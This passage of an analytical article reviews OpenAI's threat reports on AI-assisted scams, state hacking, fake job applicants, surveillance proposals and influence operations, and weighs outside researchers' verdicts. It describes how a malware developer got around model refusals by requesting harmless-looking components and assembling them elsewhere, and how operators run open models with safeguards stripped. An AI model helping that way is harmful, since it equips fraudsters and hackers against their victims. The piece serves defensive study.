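Online fraud depends on the victim's active cooperation, which Nimmo and colleagues say scammers obtain in three steps. In the "ping", the scammer makes first contact, for example through an advertisement or an unexpected text message. In the "zing", the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as excitement about easy money, fear of a loss or attraction to an invented lover. In the "sting", the scammer extracts money from the victim.

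Date Bait, which OpenAI traced to Cambodia, followed these steps closely. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a dating service called "Klub Romantis", aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent targets to Telegram.

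There, human operators and automated messages took over. The "receptionist" became more romantic and sexually explicit, then invited the man to join a dating platform. A feed on the platform congratulated fictitious clients on prizes they had won. Next, a "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, which might include buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

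At the end, the scammers invented a fee or penalty to obtain one last large sum, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run the business. They used it to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating each target's "kill" value. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI estimated that the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate on figures in the scammers' own messages.

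False Witness, also from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms and offered to recover the losses. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They promised to charge nothing until victims had their money back, then demanded a 15 percent "service fee" or a deposit in advance. They used ChatGPT most often to translate their conversations, sometimes asking it to write like a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake New York bar association membership card. OpenAI could not verify the losses, but the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the scam.

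Investigators have sometimes seen a scam from the victim's side. In 2025 an OpenAI investigator received a text message from another Cambodian operation and joined its WhatsApp group. About half a dozen accounts were discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. Nimmo and colleagues found that the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

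Some people who send such messages may be victims too. On a page about a network that advertised jobs in Cambodia, OpenAI describes conversations about apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people forced to work in scams. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it to run them. They also said that people sought this help millions of times a month, but they did not publish the underlying counts or their method.

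The estimate is less reassuring than it sounds. "Up to" means that people checked for scams at most three times as often as scammers used ChatGPT. If people made at least two million checks a month, and both uses were counted in the same way, scammers used it at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises. The comparison also ignores how many people each use affects, since a fraudulent message can go to thousands while a check protects one person.

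### Hackers and false job applicants

The state-linked hackers in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) mostly asked for research and coding help. SweetSpecter, a group probably based in China, asked about known software weaknesses and requested help with scripts. It also tried to hack OpenAI by posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support and emailing employees a malicious attachment. OpenAI's security systems kept the messages out of corporate inboxes, and the company learned of the campaign from an outside security team.

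CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacks the computers that control water and energy systems. Its attacks have included one on a water authority in Pennsylvania and one that disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days in 2023. The group used ChatGPT to look up industrial equipment and debug code. A third group, STORM-0817, also used it to debug code. OpenAI concluded that SweetSpecter had gained no capability it could not have got from public sources.

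A year later, Nimmo and colleagues reached the same conclusion about three more clusters. One was the work of a Russian-speaking malware developer, who posted evidence of the activity in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. The models refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the developer asked for components that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Refusals are a weak defence against this method because each request can look harmless on its own, so OpenAI looks for patterns across a user's behaviour.

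Users in the second cluster wrote in Korean, drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency and worked on malware. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had linked to North Korea. OpenAI did not itself attribute the activity to anyone, and it found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

The outside evidence was firmer for the third cluster, which wrote in Chinese. Someone had registered one of its ChatGPT accounts with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking the hackers, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. ChatGPT helped the hackers write more fluent emails in several languages and code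 faster, but they still left implausible contact details in their signatures.

OpenAI can judge what its models returned, but not how well the finished malware worked or how many people fell for the emails. The novelty of a technique is also only a limited measure of harm, since a group can deceive more people with an old technique if its emails contain fewer mistakes.

Hackers' use of ChatGPT can also help defenders. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users, possibly North Korean, had pasted in code containing the web addresses of previously unknown malware. OpenAI submitted the addresses to a scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the malware.

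OpenAI also found users trying to get into companies by applying for remote technology jobs as invented people. They used ChatGPT to write résumés and cover letters for these applicants, to invent other people to vouch for them, and to answer questions during interviews. Some then used it to do the job and to make excuses for avoiding video calls, so at least a few had apparently been hired. The behaviour matched North Korean schemes to earn money for the government, but OpenAI could not determine where the users were.

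By June 2025 the schemes had become more automated. Nimmo and colleagues distinguished core operators, who tried to generate résumés in bulk and recruit helpers, from probable contractors, who filled in applications and asked about their pay. Some contractors seemed to be in Africa. The core operators also looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops that others would control remotely. OpenAI could not tell how many employers the schemes had deceived.

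### Plans for surveillance

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that was promoting a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the sales material, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other platforms and searched them for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests. The operators claimed to have sent the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI named the case Peer Review.

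ChatGPT wrote and corrected the sales material, and it translated screenshots that included announcements of protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. It also debugged code that seemed intended for the tool. This was its most practical contribution, because a corrected program can keep running after its user is banned. The code mostly relied on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool or that the embassies had received anything.

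The October 2025 report described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Nimmo and colleagues stressed that the user had asked for help only with the proposal, not with building the system, and that they could not tell whether any Chinese agency had used such a system.

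Other users made smaller requests. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI concluded that all this was the work of individual users and not a sign that Chinese agencies had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale.

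## How have outside researchers judged the reports?

### What outsiders use the reports for

The week after OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, Brandt argued that AI labs should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies already do. She ran the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. In her view, the labs can see important activity that platforms and governments may miss. Regular reports would create a public record of it, give academics and journalists leads, and let other companies act.

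The Burke case supports much of this argument, because Meta removed accounts after hearing from OpenAI, and journalists later investigated the institute. The argument is weaker on the public record, because OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

Academics already use the reports as data. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) classified the misuse that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had described. They concluded that attackers use language models to speed up their work but have so far rarely used them for new kinds of attack.

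In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) used company reports to decide what to test. Most tests of hacking ability give a model a puzzle to solve alone. The reports described hackers who asked a chatbot ordinary technical questions, so the researchers wrote 100 prompts of that kind, including a question about how to search part of a Linux system for access keys. Leading models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and the researchers rated the risk as moderate.

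Papers like these depend on OpenAI's choice of cases. Happe and colleagues reached the same conclusion as OpenAI, but they can't confirm it, because they relied partly on OpenAI's reports. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also looked at figures that no AI company controls. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If phishers need cheap web addresses more than fluent emails, ChatGPT's help with the emails matters less than it seems. But these figures are three years old, and they count attacks, not the money victims lost.

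### What outsiders can check

Without access to the prompts, outsiders can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote a particular post. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), Naushad UzZaman of the company Blackbird.AI said that no reliable detector of AI-written text existed and that the available ones flagged too much human writing as AI-generated.

OpenAI's findings about the publicly visible parts of operations have held up fairly well. Journalists and Meta confirmed much of the Burke case, and VIGINUM's work led OpenAI to lower its rating of Stop News. Both operations had websites that anyone could examine. When an operation consists mostly of social media posts, outsiders may have much less evidence to check. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI published screenshots and hashtags for two Chinese cases but no list of accounts.

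A report by the security company Recorded Future shows how much more detail can be published on a similar subject. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) covers CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. The report's appendices list the sites' addresses, the servers that host them and at least 43 throwaway email accounts that the operators used to register the French sites, all of which a sceptical reader can look up.

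OpenAI gives some companies, such as Meta, more information than it publishes. How much it shares, and with whom, is mostly unknown, and it named no recipient in the June cases.

Other AI companies' reports have the same weakness. Google and Microsoft can partly make up for it because they also track hackers outside their AI products. Google owns the security company Mandiant, and Microsoft supplied the technical detail for OpenAI's first report. Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's. In March 2025 it described an "influence-as-a-service" operation with about 100 fake social media accounts.

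Happe and colleagues reached the same general conclusions from the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI has badly misjudged what its own users do, but it isn't evidence about people who avoid all three companies.

### Data centers, tariffs and OpenAI itself

The report that raised the most doubts about OpenAI's motives appeared on June 10, 2026. In it, OpenAI said it had banned two clusters of accounts, both probably in China, that had joined American arguments about technology. Many Americans were then objecting to new data centers, the computing sites that AI companies need, and some in the industry blamed China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had covered that accusation five days earlier, and the chairman of a House committee had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on it.

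The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese and had ChatGPT produce English comments and comic strips in the voices of ordinary Americans. One theme was capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The operators of the campaign argued that data centers push up these prices and that households pay for the increase. Fake accounts on X posted the material beside links to real news stories, and one of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign attacked the industry.

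The same operators also targeted Chinese speakers abroad. They posed as Chinese students, mothers and clerks living in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this use of invented immigrants was new. ChatGPT also wrote code to log in to several platforms automatically and edited a report on how to build influence on Facebook. The report recommended believable everyday personas, advertisements alongside ordinary posts, and backup accounts.

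The users in the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", made comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. They told ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Other batches attacked Israel and repeated antisemitic tropes. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform together. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. The users also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" online, and received about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

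OpenAI connected this cluster to a campaign against the company. From late 2025, accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked and that their lives had suffered. OpenAI's models had not written these posts, so the company had to base the connection on how the accounts behaved. Some reposted a text that the cluster had generated, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This suggests a link, but accounts for hire can work for several clients. OpenAI called the leak claims entirely false, but its statement is the only evidence readers have for that.

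OpenAI compared the campaign to Chinese attacks in 2022 on rare-earth mining companies. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, drew the same parallel and added that China had run accounts posing as Texans to stir up opposition to processing plants. The comparison fits the data center posts well, because their operators also posed as worried locals. OpenAI also noted that the attack on its reputation followed a tariff threat and a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. This argument is weaker, because such news is so frequent that an attack in almost any month would have followed some.

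Published accounts differ on how OpenAI rated the two operations. The full report puts "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale but doesn't rate "Data Center Bandwagon", and neither does the web version of that case, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). But in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the report, Derek B. Johnson wrote that the company had rated the campaigns 1 and 2. The 2 presumably belongs to "Data Center Bandwagon", because its posts appeared on several platforms, like those of an earlier Chinese operation that OpenAI put in Category 2. OpenAI may have given reporters that rating at its press briefing. Either rating means the operators reached hardly anyone.

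CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is "not a neutral party", since it has sought funding for its own data centers. It also noted that OpenAI had not blamed foreign propaganda for the opposition. Nimmo stressed this to reporters, saying, "The debate existed already." The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient for the company. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts "claimed" electricity prices were rising, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267 percent in areas near data centers.

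OpenAI's best defence is that its main finding, that the Chinese posts had flopped, would hardly help a company trying to discredit its opponents. The company's own interest shows more in what it chose to publish and how it presented it. It gave two operations with almost no audience their own report, in which it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". The report did contain some news, though. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, an OpenAI official said the company had apparently never before seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the data center debate.

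Press coverage sometimes left out the caveats. Bloomberg's headline *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) implies an effect that OpenAI had not found. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) referred to "China-backed operatives", which goes further than OpenAI's attribution. They also expected the findings to fuel Republican claims of foreign meddling.

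Those claims were often about Chinese money for American activists, whereas OpenAI's report is about fake accounts. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), NPR reporters examined an accusation by Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data center in Utah, that two local organisations were working for China. Both denied it. One had an income of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had received every year for a decade. OpenAI's report does not support O'Leary's accusation.

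Linvill's team at Clemson had also looked for a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centers. "We haven't found much," he told NPR. He thought Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centers, though he could not rule out secret payments.

In August, X gave OpenAI's findings some support. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that X had identified 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network, about 200 of which had posted about data centers. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that X's sample posts carried the same illustrations as OpenAI's June report. X can see account data that OpenAI can't, so its judgment that the accounts were fake is additional evidence. But X may have started its investigation from OpenAI's report, it published no list of accounts, and its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses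 that depend on data centers. The 200 accounts were only about 0.1 percent of the network, which fits Linvill's impression that data centers were a minor theme, although X did not disclose what the rest of the network posted about.

### Is it "evolution, not revolution"?

OpenAI's main conclusion is that AI helps people do familiar kinds of harm more efficiently. Nimmo calls this "evolution, not revolution", and in October 2025 he said the description still held after a year. In WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, his colleague Michael Flossman said that in every case OpenAI had disrupted, it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

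A tool that adds little to the most capable groups may still help the least capable a lot. Linvill thought that the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines would have struggled to produce fluent English a few years ago, though it is nothing new in propaganda. Happe and colleagues quote Anthropic as writing that language models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors".

The best outside test of the claim is a study of DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators used to copy articles from other sites almost word for word. On September 20, 2023, they began using GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to rewrite them with a political slant. Researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which named GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from before and after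 the change, using a collection of 22,889.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used a busy period as the baseline because output had dipped in the two months before the switch. To measure variety, they estimated each article's mix of 28 topics and calculated its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article has one topic and grows as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the researchers call this almost a doubling. The average measures how mixed individual articles were, which is not quite the same as how many subjects the site covered.

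They then ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' positions, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

This mostly supports Nimmo. The operators still stole other people's articles to make a fake news site look real, and AI let them do more of it without making the result less persuasive. But more than doubling the output is a large gain, even if the method is old. The researchers could not rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

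A larger output also doesn't guarantee a larger audience. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Dark Reading in 2024 that text-based campaigns were largely ineffective because few people read such material. The survey doesn't test his claim, since its participants had agreed to read the articles. DC Weekly did help spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and members of Congress repeated it. But that story was a carefully made fake, and the site's rewritten articles served mainly as a backdrop for it.

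DC Weekly also shows what OpenAI's reports can miss. The BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed the site in December 2023, two months before OpenAI's first report. The network behind it, CopyCop, has probably since moved to models that OpenAI can't monitor. Recorded Future found signs that the operators run versions of Meta's Llama 3 without safeguards on their own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the network's sites, has complained that Western models are biased against Russia.

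Removing a model's safeguards can make it follow instructions less reliably, and CopyCop published some articles with the model's confused replies still in them. Its operators still set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, and their stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argues that covert operators have good reason to switch to models they run themselves, because a company that hosts a model can expose them or cut them off. He had four models, small enough for high-end home computers, write 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters. The models kept to their roles and became more extreme when answering a counter-argument. A version of one of the four models, rather than people, graded all the replies, including that model's own. The study did not measure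 persuasion, but it makes it plausible that a small group could run such an operation without OpenAI or any other provider.

Olejnik also wrote that nobody had observed a confirmed state actor running a significant operation on a provider's servers. DC Weekly looks like a counterexample. Operators have also kept returning to ChatGPT. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team, for example, used an American model to attack American AI, and OpenAI could not explain why.

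Some of the users caught in the reports were careless, such as the scammer who gave "scammer" as an occupation. But the reports also include state hacking groups, which presumably accepted the risk of being caught because they wanted a good tool. All these users were willing to show part of their work to an American company, though it may have been a minor part. For example, the user who described China's "cyber special operations" had ChatGPT polish the status reports but mentioned Chinese models for the operations themselves.

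Flossman's statement therefore applies only to people whose requests OpenAI's models could refuse and whom OpenAI could ban. Someone running an uncensored model on a private server faces neither obstacle.

The conclusion has held up worst for hacking. Happe and colleagues note that in June 2025 OpenAI had seen attackers only starting to look into AI-driven break-ins. With the better models that arrived around November 2025, one research tool for automated hacking became 16 to 25 times more successful. JadePuffer, in July 2026, was the first documented case of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Attackers also used a freely available program that hacked Thailand's finance ministry autonomously.

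Flossman may have been right about the cases he had seen by October 2025, but AI now gives hackers in general more than "incremental efficiency gains." OpenAI's series has not included a hacking case since that month, so readers can't tell whether hackers using the company's own models have also gained more.
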